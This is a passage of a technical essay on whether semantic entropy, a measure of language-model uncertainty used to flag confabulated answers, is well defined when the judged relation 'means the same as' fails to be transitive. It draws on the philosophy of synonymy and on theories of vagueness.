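# Is semantic uncertainty well defined when sameness of meaning is not transitive?

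## What semantic uncertainty measures, and the step that assumes transitivity

Semantic uncertainty is a language model's uncertainty about what to say, as opposed to how to word it. Engineers measure it mainly to catch errors, since a model that gives a different answer each time someone asks the same question is probably guessing. *Semantic Uncertainty* (Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar, 2023) introduced the best-known measure, semantic entropy. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) revised it and tested it more widely.

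To measure semantic uncertainty, one asks a model the same question several times, groups the answers that mean the same, and computes how widely the answers spread over the groups. This is unambiguous only if "means the same as" sorts the answers in exactly one way. For that, the relation must be transitive, meaning that if A means the same as B, and B means the same as C, then A means the same as C. The relation computed in practice is sometimes not transitive, and it is then unclear what the number measures, or whether it measures anything definite.

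### Wording and meaning

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the question and whatever it has written so far. Xia, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Uncertainty Estimation Methods on Large Language Models*, describe the loop: the program picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats until it picks an end marker or hits a length limit. Sampling means picking at random in this way, and it is why one question can bring back several answers. The probability of a whole answer *s* to a question *x* is the product of the probabilities of its tokens:

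$$p(s\mid x)=\prod_i p(s_i\mid s_{<i},x)$$

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is. It is the negative of the sum of each probability times its natural logarithm, which gives a value in nats. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain and ln *K* when *K* outcomes are equally likely, so two equally likely answers give 0.69 and ten give 2.30.

Entropy computed directly over a model's answers counts two wordings of the same meaning as separate outcomes. Kuhn and colleagues illustrate this with the question "What is the capital of France?" If a model answers "Paris" with probability 0.5, "Rome" with 0.4 and "London" with 0.1, the entropy is 0.94. If "It's Paris" replaces "Rome", the probabilities don't change, so the entropy over strings is still 0.94, even though the model now names Paris nine times out of ten. Adding the probabilities of the two Paris answers gives 0.9 for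 Paris and 0.1 for London, and the entropy falls to 0.33.

The other 0.62 nats were uncertainty about whether to write "Paris" or "It's Paris". Merging outcomes cannot raise entropy, so entropy over strings overstates uncertainty over meanings unless each meaning has only one wording.

To state this in general, Kuhn and colleagues suppose that every possible answer belongs to exactly one meaning class *c*, the set of all strings that mean the same thing. The probability of a class is the total probability of its members, and semantic entropy (SE) is the entropy of the classes:

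$$p(c\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c}p(s\mid x),\qquad SE(x)=-\sum_c p(c\mid x)\,\ln p(c\mid x)$$

Nobody can list every string a model might produce, so the estimate comes from a few samples, often ten. Kuhn and colleagues averaged −ln *p* over the groups they found and called the result unbiased. But with each group counted once, their printed formula gives 1.20 for the Paris example, even with the exact probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, because the rare answer counts as much as the common one. Farquhar and colleagues instead weight each group by its probability, rescaled so that the probabilities of the groups found sum to 1, which gives the correct 0.33. In OATML's blog post *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, the Oxford group behind both papers says that this change gave much better results, and that software bugs had made its 2023 results much worse than they should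 have been.

The probability of a long answer is tiny simply because it is the product of more token probabilities, so Farquhar and colleagues use the mean of the log-probabilities instead of their sum. They concede that this has little theoretical backing, and the resulting weights are no longer the model's own probabilities.

A simpler version, which they call discrete semantic entropy, needs no token probabilities at all. If $n_c$ of the $M$ sampled answers land in group *c*, the estimate is

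$$\widehat{SE}(x)=-\sum_c \frac{n_c}{M}\,\ln\frac{n_c}{M}$$

This version suits models whose probabilities are unavailable, as GPT-4's were when Farquhar and colleagues ran their tests. They found that it performs about as well as the other version.

### What a clean grouping requires

All these formulas apply to answers that have already been grouped. Both papers form the groups by assuming that "means the same as" is an equivalence relation, which means it is reflexive (every answer matches itself), symmetric (if A matches B, then B matches A), and transitive (if A matches B and B matches C, then A matches C). Many familiar relations have only the first two properties, and mathematicians call these tolerance relations. For example, in a row of paint samples, each shade may look the same as its neighbor while the two ends look different.

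*A statistically consistent measure of Semantic Variability using Language Models* (Liu, 2025) states that an equivalence relation is both necessary and sufficient for dividing texts into disjoint groups, and the grouping step relies on this fact. More exactly, if a set of verdicts is reflexive and symmetric, then some partition (a division that puts each answer in exactly one group) agrees with every verdict if and only if the verdicts are also transitive.

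If a partition agrees with every verdict, the verdicts are transitive. Suppose A matches B and B matches C. Then A is in B's group, and so is C. Since B belongs to only one group, A and C are in the same group, so A must match C.

If the verdicts are transitive, there is only one way to partition the answers so that two answers share a group exactly when they match. Each answer's group contains every answer that matches it, including itself, by reflexivity. If the groups of A and B share an answer D, then A matches D and D matches B, so A matches B, and any answer that matches one also matches the other. Two groups that overlap are therefore identical, so the groups form a partition. It is the only one because the verdicts determine whether each pair belongs together.

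Kuhn and colleagues count two answers as equivalent when each entails the other in the context of the question, a criterion known as bidirectional entailment. This relation is transitive in principle, because logical entailment is transitive. But a program can't observe entailment directly, so they estimated it with DeBERTa-large, a fairly small language model trained for natural language inference (NLI), the task of labelling a pair of texts as entailment, neutral or contradiction. The model labels one pair at a time, and nothing in its construction forces its label for A and C to be consistent with its labels for A and B and for B and C.

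### One comparison per group

The 2023 algorithm goes through the sampled answers in order:

1. Put the first answer in a group of its own. It becomes that group's representative.
2. Take the next answer and compare it with the representative of each existing group. Attach the question to both texts, since "Paris" on its own asserts nothing, and ask the judge whether the representative entails the new answer and whether the new answer entails the representative.
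3. If both labels are "entailment", add the new answer to that group.
4. If the new answer matches no representative, start a new group with it as the representative.
5. Repeat until no answers remain.

Comparing answers only with group representatives saves work. Ten answers form 45 pairs, but if all ten mean the same, the algorithm makes only 9 comparisons. Kuhn and colleagues explicitly justify this shortcut by the transitivity of semantic equivalence. Farquhar and colleagues give the same reason and add that they pick the first member of each group arbitrarily. The shortcut loses nothing if the judge is transitive, but if it isn't, any inconsistency among the 36 pairs skipped in this example goes undetected.

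Kuhn and colleagues acknowledge this gap in an appendix. They write that their judge makes some errors and is slightly "soft", sometimes treating two answers as equivalent when their meanings differ a little. They concede that the relation it computes is therefore not strictly transitive, that there may be no unique set of classes, and that the groups might depend on the order of comparison. They report no noticeable problem in practice, because the equivalences usually looked clear-cut when they inspected the outputs, and they leave the matter to future algorithms.

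That is candid but weak evidence. The appendix contains no count of intransitive cases and no trial that shuffled the same answers and regrouped them. Inspecting finished groups is a poor way to find out what a different order would have produced. Even so, the procedure has stayed in use. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) also assigns answers greedily to classes by strict two-way entailment.

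### Three answers are enough

The smallest case that breaks the algorithm has three answers. The judge matches A with B and B with C, but not A with C. Three such answers form an intransitive triple.

Such triples can arise even when a judge labels every pair correctly. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service. Some sampled answers gave the year 1998 and others gave 1 October 1998. Strict two-way entailment put these in different groups, since the year does not entail the day, and the method wrongly flagged the model as making things up. In a separate experiment on biographies, they used a relaxed rule, which accepts a pair when at least one direction is entailment and neither is contradiction. That rule would match "1998" with 1 October 1998. It would also match "1998" with a hypothetical third answer, 5 March 1998, but the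 two full dates contradict each other, so the three answers would form an intransitive triple.

What the algorithm returns for the triple depends on which answer comes first:

| First answer | Groups | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| B | {A, B, C} | 0 |
| A | {A, B} and {C} | 0.637 |
| C | {B, C} and {A} | 0.637 |

If B comes first, it becomes the representative, and A and C both match it and join its group, so the algorithm never compares them with each other. If A comes first, B joins A's group whether it arrives second or third, while C doesn't match A and starts its own group. The two groups hold two-thirds and one-third of the answers, so the entropy is −(2/3) ln(2/3) − (1/3) ln(1/3) = 0.637. If C comes first, B joins C's group, A starts its own, and the entropy is the same.

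The gap is large, since a score of 0 indicates no uncertainty about meaning, while 0.637 is close to the 0.693 of a model that splits its answers evenly between two meanings. Agreement with the judge can't decide between the three possible groupings, because each contradicts exactly one of the judge's three verdicts. With token probabilities in place of frequencies, the triple can yield three different values. If A, B and C have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the score is 0.50 starting from A, 0 starting from B and 0.69 starting from C.

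### A useful score without a settled meaning

Despite this, semantic entropy did predict errors. Such predictions are usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a random wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a random right one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. With the 30-billion-parameter OPT model, Kuhn and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.83 for semantic entropy on the trivia questions of the TriviaQA dataset, against 0.80 for length-normalized entropy over strings. Ten sampled answers contained 3.89 distinct meanings on average when the model was wrong and 1.89 when it was right.

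Farquhar and colleagues made the method widely known a year later with a result in *Nature*. Across 30 combinations of five question sets and six models, they reported a mean AUROC of 0.790 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.691 for naive entropy and 0.698 for asking the model whether its own answer was true.

Those figures are out of date. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested newer models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini, and found an average of 0.761 for semantic entropy. It ranked tenth among eleven sampling-based methods, though the best reached only 0.783. Hoche, Guimard and Franchi (2026), in *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence*, measured 0.610 over 18 combinations of models and datasets with an off-the-shelf NLI judge. Replacing that judge with a comparison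 trained for the purpose, while keeping the same entropy calculation, raised the figure to 0.726. The two papers' models and questions differ too much for a direct comparison, but the increase within the second shows how much the result depends on the judge.

A high AUROC is also little evidence that the score has a correct value. Doubling every entropy would leave AUROC unchanged, because it depends only on how the answers are ranked. AUROC also compares that ranking with correctness, which semantic entropy doesn't measure. A model that repeats the same falsehood ten times has a semantic entropy of 0. Farquhar and colleagues therefore claim to detect only "confabulations", answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) go further in *Position*, arguing that semantic entropy is a form of clustering and measures consistency, not truth. They also argue that it is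 only as valid as its groups, since a bad grouping splits one belief into several and inflates the score.

### Three ways to be well defined

Whether semantic entropy is "well defined" is really three questions, and a good answer to one can leave the others open.

It is unclear whether semantic entropy has a true value to measure. Its formula assumes that answers can be sorted into classes by meaning, but Kuhn and colleagues introduce the relation that defines those classes as a placeholder, noting that theories of meaning are contested. Whether two answers mean the same also depends on context. OATML mentions a case in which the system treated "brain" and "central nervous system" as the same answer, although they are different answers to the question, which was about what encephalitis inflames. Semantic entropy is a definite property of a model and a prompt if the question and the purpose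 always determine which answers mean the same, and the resulting relation is transitive. If they sometimes leave this open, there may be no single correct value to estimate.

Another question is whether the procedure returns one value for one set of answers. The triple shows that the 2023 algorithm may not, because its result can depend on the order in which it processes the answers. An easy fix, such as always using alphabetical order, would make the value repeatable. But alphabetical order has nothing to do with meaning, so repeatability would be no reason to believe the value.

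The last is whether the estimate approaches the true quantity as the number of samples grows. For the discrete version, Farquhar and colleagues appeal to the law of large numbers, which concerns the share of samples that fall into a fixed category. The categories are not fixed in advance if an answer's group depends on which answers came before it, so the appeal needs a further argument. Liu knew of no earlier proof that estimators of this kind converge, and supplied one for a different procedure. It treats the judge as random, with one probability of saying "same" for pairs that share a meaning and another for pairs that do not. Later work has sharpened the theory, including *Meaning-Dependent Judge Sensitivity Changes the Minimax Rate of Semantic Entropy* (2026), which deals with a judge that recognizes some meanings more reliably than others. These results assume that a true set of meanings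 exists, treat intransitive verdicts as noise around it, and show how to recover the entropy on that assumption.

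## Deciding what counts as the same meaning

If each sentence has exactly one meaning, then sameness of meaning must be transitive. Let *m*(A) be the meaning of A, so that "A means the same as B" is the claim that *m*(A) = *m*(B). If *m*(A) = *m*(B) and *m*(B) = *m*(C), then *m*(A) = *m*(C), because identity is transitive. This argument uses no facts about language, and it applies equally to birthdays. Each person has only one, so people can be sorted by birthday into groups that don't overlap.

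The converse is also true. An equivalence relation puts each item in exactly one class, so a relation between answers is an equivalence relation only if each answer can be given a single label such that two answers match exactly when their labels are the same.

An intransitive triple therefore means that either the relation in use is not identity of meaning or some of the answers don't have exactly one meaning. Ambiguity is an easy example of the second case. American readers take "3/4/1998" as 4 March and British readers take it as 3 April. The string shares one reading with "4 March 1998" and another with "3 April 1998", but those two share no reading with each other. Choosing one reading before comparing the strings restores transitivity. So does requiring their full sets of readings to match, which puts the three strings in three classes.

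The argument is valid, but it leaves open what *m* is. Farquhar and colleagues also leave this open, on the grounds that many disputes about meaning can be set aside for a specific model and use. However, they define the relation as holding between sentences that "mean the same thing", and a few lines later describe the members of a class as expressing "a similar meaning". The identity argument applies to sameness of meaning but not to similarity.

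### Mutual entailment and necessary truths

The most precise candidate for *m* comes from logic. Let [A] be the set of possible cases in which A is true. A strictly entails B when B is true in every case where A is true, which means [A] is contained in [B].

Entailment is reflexive because every set contains itself. It is also transitive, because if [A] lies inside [B] and [B] lies inside [C], then [A] lies inside [C]. Entailment isn't symmetric, but mutual entailment is, by definition. A and B entail each other exactly when [A] and [B] are the same set of cases, so mutual entailment is an equivalence relation. A judge that applied it without error would never produce an intransitive triple.

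Treating sentences as having the same meaning whenever they are true in the same possible cases merges too many of them. "17 is prime" and Fermat's last theorem are both true in every possible case, so they entail each other and count as one meaning. Necessary falsehoods also merge, which matters for arithmetic. Suppose a model, asked for 17 × 23, gives ten different wrong products. None of these answers is true in any possible case, so all ten form one group with an entropy of 0, whereas a reader would count ten meanings and an entropy of 2.30. If some of the samples give the correct answer, 391, there are at most two groups, and the entropy can't exceed 0.69 however much the wrong answers vary.

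SVAMP, a dataset of elementary arithmetic word problems that Farquhar and colleagues used, raises the same difficulty. If a problem says "Jack has 8 apples and gives away 3", the answers "6 are left" and "7 are left" both contradict it. By strict logic a contradiction entails everything, so each wrong answer, combined with the problem, entails the other, and the two count as having the same meaning. Any sensible judge would label the two answers a contradiction. That label is right for measuring uncertainty, but it means that the judge is not estimating strict entailment, so the proof that strict entailment is transitive doesn't apply to whatever it is estimating. Farquhar and colleagues present mutual entailment as a necessary condition for sameness of meaning and acknowledge that it is sometimes not sufficient.

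### Making meanings finer

Philosophers ran into this problem long before language models, because a person can believe one necessary truth and not another. In *Meaning and Necessity* (1947), Rudolf Carnap proposed a stricter relation, intensional isomorphism, which requires two sentences to have the same structure, with logically equivalent parts in corresponding places. For example, "2 + 5 > 3" is logically equivalent to both the same inequality in Roman numerals and "7 > 3", but it is isomorphic only to the first, because "7" has no parts to pair with "2" and "5".

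This relation is transitive because it again compares a single thing for each sentence, its structure with the parts filled in. It separates the ten wrong products, but it also separates ordinary paraphrases. "The service launched in 1998" and "1998 was the year in which the service launched" have different structures, but a measure of semantic uncertainty should put them in the same group.

Benson Mates argued in *Synonymity* (1950) that even Carnap's relation is too loose. His argument works against any theory on which two different expressions can be exact synonyms. Take "Greek" and "Hellene", and compare these two sentences:

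- Whoever believes that Socrates was a Greek believes that Socrates was a Greek.
- Whoever believes that Socrates was a Greek believes that Socrates was a Hellene.

The sentences differ only by a swap of synonyms, so they ought to mean the same. Yet "nobody doubts that" followed by the first sentence is true, while the same words followed by the second may be false, because somebody might well doubt it. If sentences with the same meaning can always replace each other without changing the truth of a larger sentence that contains them, these two differ in meaning.

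Alonzo Church replied in *Intensional Isomorphism and Identity of Belief* (1954) that the doubt is really about English words. He used "fortnight" and "period of fourteen days", which German renders with the same phrase. A pair of sentences like Mates's therefore becomes a single sentence in German, which leaves no second belief to doubt. The reply depends on the translation losing nothing that matters, which a defender of Mates would deny. Hilary Putnam, also writing in 1954, conceded more to Mates. He accepted that the sentences really differ and attributed the difference to their logical form, because the first repeats a word where the second doesn't.

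The philosopher Nelson Goodman (1949), in *On Likeness of Meaning*, had already concluded that no two words mean exactly the same. He wanted to explain meaning by what words apply to, without appeal to ideas or essences. But "centaur" and "unicorn" both apply to nothing and still differ in meaning, so Goodman looked at compounds as well. Some pictures are centaur-pictures and not unicorn-pictures, and the two words differ in meaning because these compounds apply to different things. Two words therefore mean the same only if all their matching compounds also apply to the same things.

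No two different words pass that test. Goodman would say that the phrase "a Greek who is not a Hellene" is a Greek-description but not a Hellene-description, and one can build such a phrase for any two words. He proposed that we stop talking about sameness of meaning and speak instead of degrees and kinds of likeness.

*A reconception of meaning* disputes the proof. It argues that Goodman's step amounts to admitting contexts that quote the words, where words differ trivially ("Greek" has five letters and "Hellene" has seven), and that Goodman himself rules such contexts out. It recommends admitting them and keeping his view that synonymy is a matter of degree, with identity of expression as the limiting case.

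If Goodman is right, exact sameness of meaning is still transitive, because each expression matches only itself. But every string then becomes its own class, and semantic entropy turns back into entropy over strings. In the Paris example, the score rises from 0.33 to 0.94, because the measure no longer counts paraphrases together. Likeness above some cutoff would merge the two answers again, but such a relation is in general only a tolerance relation, which need not be transitive. A defender of semantic entropy needs a relation that merges paraphrases while still comparing one definite thing per answer.

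### Whether there are meanings to compare

W. V. Quine's deeper doubt is whether the function *m* exists. In *Two Dogmas of Empiricism* (1951), he looked for a test of synonymy that doesn't already assume synonymy. Under one candidate, two expressions are synonyms if swapping them never makes a true sentence false. In a language that can only describe which things have which properties, "creature with a heart" and "creature with kidneys" pass this test, assuming that every animal with one has the other. They fail the test if the language also includes "necessarily", since creatures with hearts don't necessarily have kidneys. But Quine argued that understanding "necessarily" in this sense requires already knowing which sentences are true by virtue of their meaning, which is as obscure as synonymy.

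Paul Grice and Peter Strawson replied in *In Defense of a Dogma* (1956) that many respectable terms can be defined only through one another, and that people who learn the word "synonymous" go on to agree about cases they have not seen before. They also argued that if it makes no sense to ask whether two sentences mean the same thing, it is hard to see how it could make sense to say that a sentence means anything.

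This is a good reply to the charge that the distinction is empty. It gives less support to a measure that needs non-overlapping groups, because people can agree about which pairs match without those judgments being transitive. For example, they can agree that each paint sample in a row looks like the next, and also that the first and last look different.

Quine's later argument, in *Word and Object* (1960), threatens the uniqueness of sameness of meaning rather than its transitivity. He held that two manuals for translating a language could both fit everything its speakers are disposed to say and still conflict. Each manual gives a transitive relation, since two sentences count as having the same meaning if the manual translates them alike. But the same answers could have different semantic entropies under different manuals, and there would be no fact about which was correct.

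This worry is remote for the answers that people feed into semantic entropy. Quine's example is a foreign word that might mean "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part", but it takes some effort to imagine translation manuals that disagree about whether "Paris" and "It's Paris" mean the same thing. Researchers much more commonly get conflicting values because they use different tests of equivalence.

### When one answer says more than another

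Farquhar and colleagues used the relaxed rule, one of these tests, in their experiment on biographies. They had GPT-4 write about 21 people and extracted 150 factual claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions, and for each question GPT-4 gave three new answers, which they grouped together with the original claim. They chose DeBERTa as the judge because it gave the best results in training, but it missed slightly more true matches than GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The relaxed rule compensates for this by accepting entailment in one direction. For the main question-answering experiments, they used GPT-3.5 and strict two-way entailment.

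The relaxed rule matches A and B if one of the sets of cases [A] and [B] contains the other and they share at least one case. "1998" therefore matches both "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998", even though the two dates exclude each other. A better judge cannot remove this failure of transitivity, because the rule itself produces it.

Transitivity can fail even without a contradiction. *Granuscore* (2026), which proposes a score for how general a text is, lists increasingly general sentences, from "He fixed his CUBE road bike using a rusty wrench" (a score of 51.60) to "He fixed his bike using a tool" (78.15). Each sentence entails all the more general ones, so every pair matches under the relaxed rule and transitivity holds. It fails when sentences generalize different details. "He fixed his road bike using a tool" and "He fixed his bike using a wrench" both match "He fixed his bike using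 a tool". They are compatible, but neither entails the other, so they don't match each other.

The rule is transitive only if the answers form one chain from specific to general, or several chains with no entailments between them. It is easy to find answers that don't fit this pattern. Suppose a model answers a question about someone's birthplace with "France", "Paris", "Lyon" and "Marseille". The three cities conflict with one another, but each matches "France". The 2023 algorithm gives an entropy of 0 if "France" comes first and 1.04 otherwise. The score of 0 is the dangerous one because it indicates complete certainty even though the model has named three different cities.

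One looser test appears in *Source code for lm_polygraph.estimators.num_sem_sets*, part of LM-Polygraph, a software library for estimating the uncertainty of language models. The code counts two answers as a match if the judge scores entailment higher than contradiction in both directions, however high the score for "neutral". It then groups all answers connected by a chain of matches, which makes the final grouping transitive and independent of order. But if "France" matches Paris, Lyon and Marseille, all three cities always end up in the same group.

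### What a reader would infer

The proof about mutual entailment also depends on entailment having no exceptions, but the field that produced NLI models never defined it that way. Ido Dagan, Oren Glickman and Bernardo Magnini (2005), in *The PASCAL Recognising Textual Entailment Challenge*, which set up the task in roughly its present form, say that a text entails a hypothesis if a typical human reader of the text would infer that the hypothesis is most likely true. Torres-Moreno, Hermosillo-Valadez and Reig-Alamillo (2026), in *Linguistic Features for Interpretable Textual Entailment*, still use much the same notion, asking whether a person given the premise would rationally judge the hypothesis true. Their example, inferring "A person is walking" from "A blonde woman is walking", is logically valid, but the definition also allows many inferences that are not. *Tiered Clustering to Improve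 Lexical Entailment* (2014) calls entailment between sentences more a matter of common sense than of logic.

The words "most likely" are enough to break transitivity. Take twelve equally likely cases and three claims:

| Claim | True in cases | Share also covered by B | Share also covered by C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 to 10 | 9 of 10 | 8 of 10 |
| B | 2 to 11 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| C | 3 to 12 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

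Suppose one claim entails another if the second is true in at least 90% of the cases where the first is. A and B can then entail each other, and so can B and C, while A and C are each true in only 80% of the cases where the other is. Mutual entailment in this sense is therefore not transitive, even when the probabilities are exact.

A stricter threshold delays the failure but doesn't prevent it. Suppose all the claims are equally probable and each step in a chain can lose up to a share ε of the cases. Then at least 1 − 2ε of the cases remain after the two steps from A to C, and at least 1 − *n*ε remain after *n* steps. With ε = 0.1, this lower bound reaches zero after ten steps, and the worst case can occur. If the first claim is true in cases 1 to 10, the second in cases 2 to 11, and so on, then the eleventh is true in cases 11 to 20. Each claim matches the next, but the first and eleventh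 are never true together. The sorites paradox, or paradox of the heap, has the same structure.

Requiring entailment in both directions does prevent some failures of transitivity. One-way inference of this kind can fail completely in two steps. If Pingu is a penguin, then Pingu is certainly a bird, and a bird can probably fly, but penguins can't fly. The two-way test blocks the first step because few birds are penguins, while the relaxed rule doesn't block it.

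Logicians have developed graded versions of entailment that track how much similarity can be lost along a chain. In *Logic for approximate entailment in ordered universes of discourse* (2018), similarity has a degree, and an operation on degrees replaces ordinary transitivity. A and C must be at least as similar as the combined degrees for A with B and B with C. If the operation adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, then 0.9 and 0.9 combine to 0.8, as in the table. This graded form of transitivity holds as long as the degrees are kept. Replacing them with a yes-or-no cutoff can make the relation intransitive, and a partition requires a cutoff.

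Similar cases can arise with long passages. Farquhar and colleagues remark that equivalence becomes trickier for these, since they contain many claims and may agree only in part. Suppose three biographies make ten claims each, and a reader treats two as equivalent if they share at least nine. If the second replaces one of the first's claims, and the third keeps that change and replaces another claim, the second is equivalent to both the first and the third, but the first and third share only eight claims and so are not equivalent. Farquhar and colleagues avoided this particular problem by splitting passages into single claims before comparing anything.

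### Equivalence relative to a question

None of these relations depends on what the person asking wanted to know, though that can affect which answers should count as the same. For the question about BSkyB's launch, Farquhar and colleagues print three of the sampled answers, one with only the year and two with the full date. Separating the year-only answer from the other two gives an entropy of 0.637. They regard this split as a mistake here, because the exact day is probably irrelevant, but say it would have been correct in other contexts.

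We can make this precise by treating a question as having a fixed list of complete answers. "In which year did it launch?" has one for each year, and "On which day?" has one for each day. A reply rules out some complete answers and leaves others open. Two replies are equivalent relative to the question if they leave exactly the same complete answers open. Since this compares only the set each reply leaves open, it is an equivalence relation by the argument from identity, even for replies that answer the question only in part.

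"When did it launch?" doesn't settle which list applies. The answers "1998", "1 October 1998" and "5 March 1998" show how much hangs on it:

| Test of equivalence | Groups | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual entailment | three | 1.10 |
| Relaxed rule | one or two, depending on order | 0 or 0.637 |
| Relative to "In which year?" | one | 0 |
| Relative to "On which day?" | three | 1.10 |

The two specific questions give different values, and both are right, because a historian and a person who only needs the year have different uncertainties about the same model. The relaxed rule is worse because its two values come only from processing in a different order, not from a difference in purpose.

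Including the question in the judge's input does not by itself achieve this. It turns a fragment such as "Paris" into a claim, but it doesn't determine how much detail matters. Farquhar and colleagues included the question in their GPT-3.5 prompt but still asked whether one answer "semantically entails" the other, and an answer that gives only the year doesn't entail one that gives the day, whatever the question was. To decide which answers were correct, they asked GPT-4 whether the proposed answer means the same as the expected one "within the context of the question". So they graded answers by one relation and grouped them by another, and the two relations give different results in the BSkyB case.

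*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* leaves the question out of the judge's input, after a comparison in which judging without the question matched a person's groupings about as well as an LLM judge did. Its main experiments called for complete sentences, which usually repeat most of the question, so leaving it out may matter little, but this would be harder to defend with one-word answers.

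Judging sameness relative to a question helps only if the question is the same for every pair. Suppose the answers are three candidate launch dates: 1 October 1998, 5 March 1998 and 5 March 1999. The first two match on "In which year?", the last two match on "On what date is the anniversary?", and the first and third match on neither. Each relation is transitive, but a judge that compares the first pair by year and the second by anniversary produces an intransitive triple. This can happen without any error about the dates, because a judge that sees only two answers at a time may treat a different feature as relevant each time. Requiring a match on both questions would restore transitivity, since each relation is transitive, but it would split the answers more finely.

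Hoche and colleagues train a model to compare answers only by the fact that answers the question. Extra words are a serious problem for entailment. An off-the-shelf NLI model gave an average similarity of only 0.29 to pairs such as "It is Paris." and "The capital city of France is indeed Paris." To get training examples without human-labeled pairs, they sampled answers from a language model and had a second model mark each one right or wrong. They treat two right answers to the same question as a match, and a right and a wrong answer as a mismatch. They explicitly assume that all correct answers to a question belong to one class of meaning.

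That works for the capital of France but fails for "Name a continent on Earth", an example that *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* gives when describing a set of 131 questions, each with several right answers. (One, which asks for a piece by Beethoven, has 722.) The training rule would treat "Asia" and "Africa" as the same answer. That may be better for catching errors, since a model that names a different continent each time hasn't made a mistake. But a model that picks evenly among all seven would score 0, even though its uncertainty about which meaning to express is ln 7, or 1.95. The trained comparison also returns a degree of similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors, so grouping answers requires a cutoff. Three vectors spaced 40 degrees apart in a plane have similarities of 0.77 between neighbors and 0.17 between the ends, so they form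 an intransitive triple with a cutoff of 0.7.

Even when the question and the list of complete answers are fixed, some replies are hard to classify. "In the late 1990s" surely leaves 1998 open and rules out 1991, but it's hard to say whether it leaves 1995 or 1996 open. Two people who agree on the question, the purpose and the definition could still disagree about which years the reply leaves open, and so about which other replies it matches.

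## Deciding what to do with borderline cases: theories of vagueness

Philosophers call expressions with borderline cases, such as "the late 1990s", vague, and "means the same as" is one of them. This causes trouble well beyond the hard cases, because vague words give rise to the sorites paradox. The name comes from the Greek *soros*, "heap", and the paradox usually goes back to Eubulides in the fourth century BC. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* sets out, it runs roughly as follows:

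- Premise 1: One grain of wheat is not a heap.
- Premise 2: If one grain is not a heap, neither are two.
- Premise 3: If two grains are not a heap, neither are three.
- The remaining premises go on in this way up to a million grains.
- Conclusion: A million grains are not a heap.

Every premise looks true, and each step only infers "Q" from "P" and "if P then Q", but the conclusion is false.

The same argument works for paraphrases. Suppose someone asks a model how long an outage lasted. Let S60 be "The outage lasted about 60 minutes", S61 the same sentence with 61 in place of 60, and so on up to S120.

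- Premise 1: S60 means the same as S60.
- Premise 2: If S60 means the same as S60, then S61 means the same as S60.
- Premise 3: If S61 means the same as S60, then S62 means the same as S60.
- Premises 4 to 61 go on in this way up to S120.
- Conclusion: S120 means the same as S60.

Hardly anyone would say that "about 60 minutes" and "about 61 minutes" mean different things in a report of an outage, but "about one hour" and "about two hours" plainly do.

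Crispin Wright (1975), in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates*, called a word tolerant if a small enough change never affects whether it applies. For sameness of meaning, the tolerance principle is that a one-minute change never affects whether a sentence means the same as a given one. Since every sentence means the same as itself, the principle implies that each sentence also means the same as its neighbor. By transitivity, S60 then means the same as S62, S63 and eventually S120. All 61 sentences are therefore in one class, so a model that chose evenly among them would have a semantic entropy of 0. If they had 61 separate meanings, the entropy would be ln 61, or 4.11.

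We have to reject some part of this reasoning, which could be tolerance, transitivity, or the assumption that inferences that are safe individually remain safe in a long chain.

### Matching without transitivity

In *The Structure of Appearance* (1951), published two years after his paper against exact synonymy, Goodman discussed matching, a relation that seems to hold between neighboring colors in a series without being transitive. Two colors match if an observer can't tell them apart. As in the row of paint samples, a chain of matches can join colors that visibly differ, so matching can't be the same as having the same color.

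Goodman's solution was to count two colors as identical when they match exactly the same colors. This is an equivalence relation because it holds exactly when the two colors have equal sets of matches. The same test can be applied to answers. Suppose answer A is "about 60 minutes", B is "about 70 minutes" and C is "about 80 minutes", and a judge accepts differences of up to ten minutes. Then A matches A and B, B matches all three, and C matches B and C. These three sets differ, so Goodman's test gives three meanings.

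Michael Dummett objected that Goodman's test doesn't pick out anything we would normally call an appearance. *The Phenomena of Vagueness* (Graff, 1997) explains Dummett's example of an observer who can tell two clock hands apart only when the angle between them is more than 90 degrees. This observer seems able to distinguish about four positions, but Goodman's test gives infinitely many, because for any two different positions, however close, a third hand can be within 90 degrees of one and more than 90 degrees from the other.

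The test works no better for answers. With the ten-minute judge, it gives every sentence in the whole chain from S60 to S120 a separate meaning. In a small sample, whether it groups two answers together depends on which other answers were drawn. For example, A and B form one group if they are the only answers drawn, but they are separated if C is drawn too.

The psychologist R. Duncan Luce found the same pattern in preferences. Economists generally assumed that indifference is transitive, which let them sort goods into classes within which a person has no preference. Luce (1956), in *Semiorders and a Theory of Utility Discrimination*, dropped that assumption. His example is a person who prefers coffee with one cube of sugar to coffee with five. If 401 cups range from one cube to five in steps of a hundredth of a cube, the person can't taste the difference between neighboring cups and so is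 indifferent between them, but still prefers the first cup to the last.

Luce's semiorders describe this structure. In the simplest case, each cup has a numerical value, and the person prefers one cup to another only if its value is higher by more than a fixed threshold. If the difference is smaller, the person is indifferent. Preference is then transitive but indifference is not, though indifference still follows rules. For example, if the person is indifferent between two cups, they are also indifferent between either of those cups and any cup whose value lies between them.

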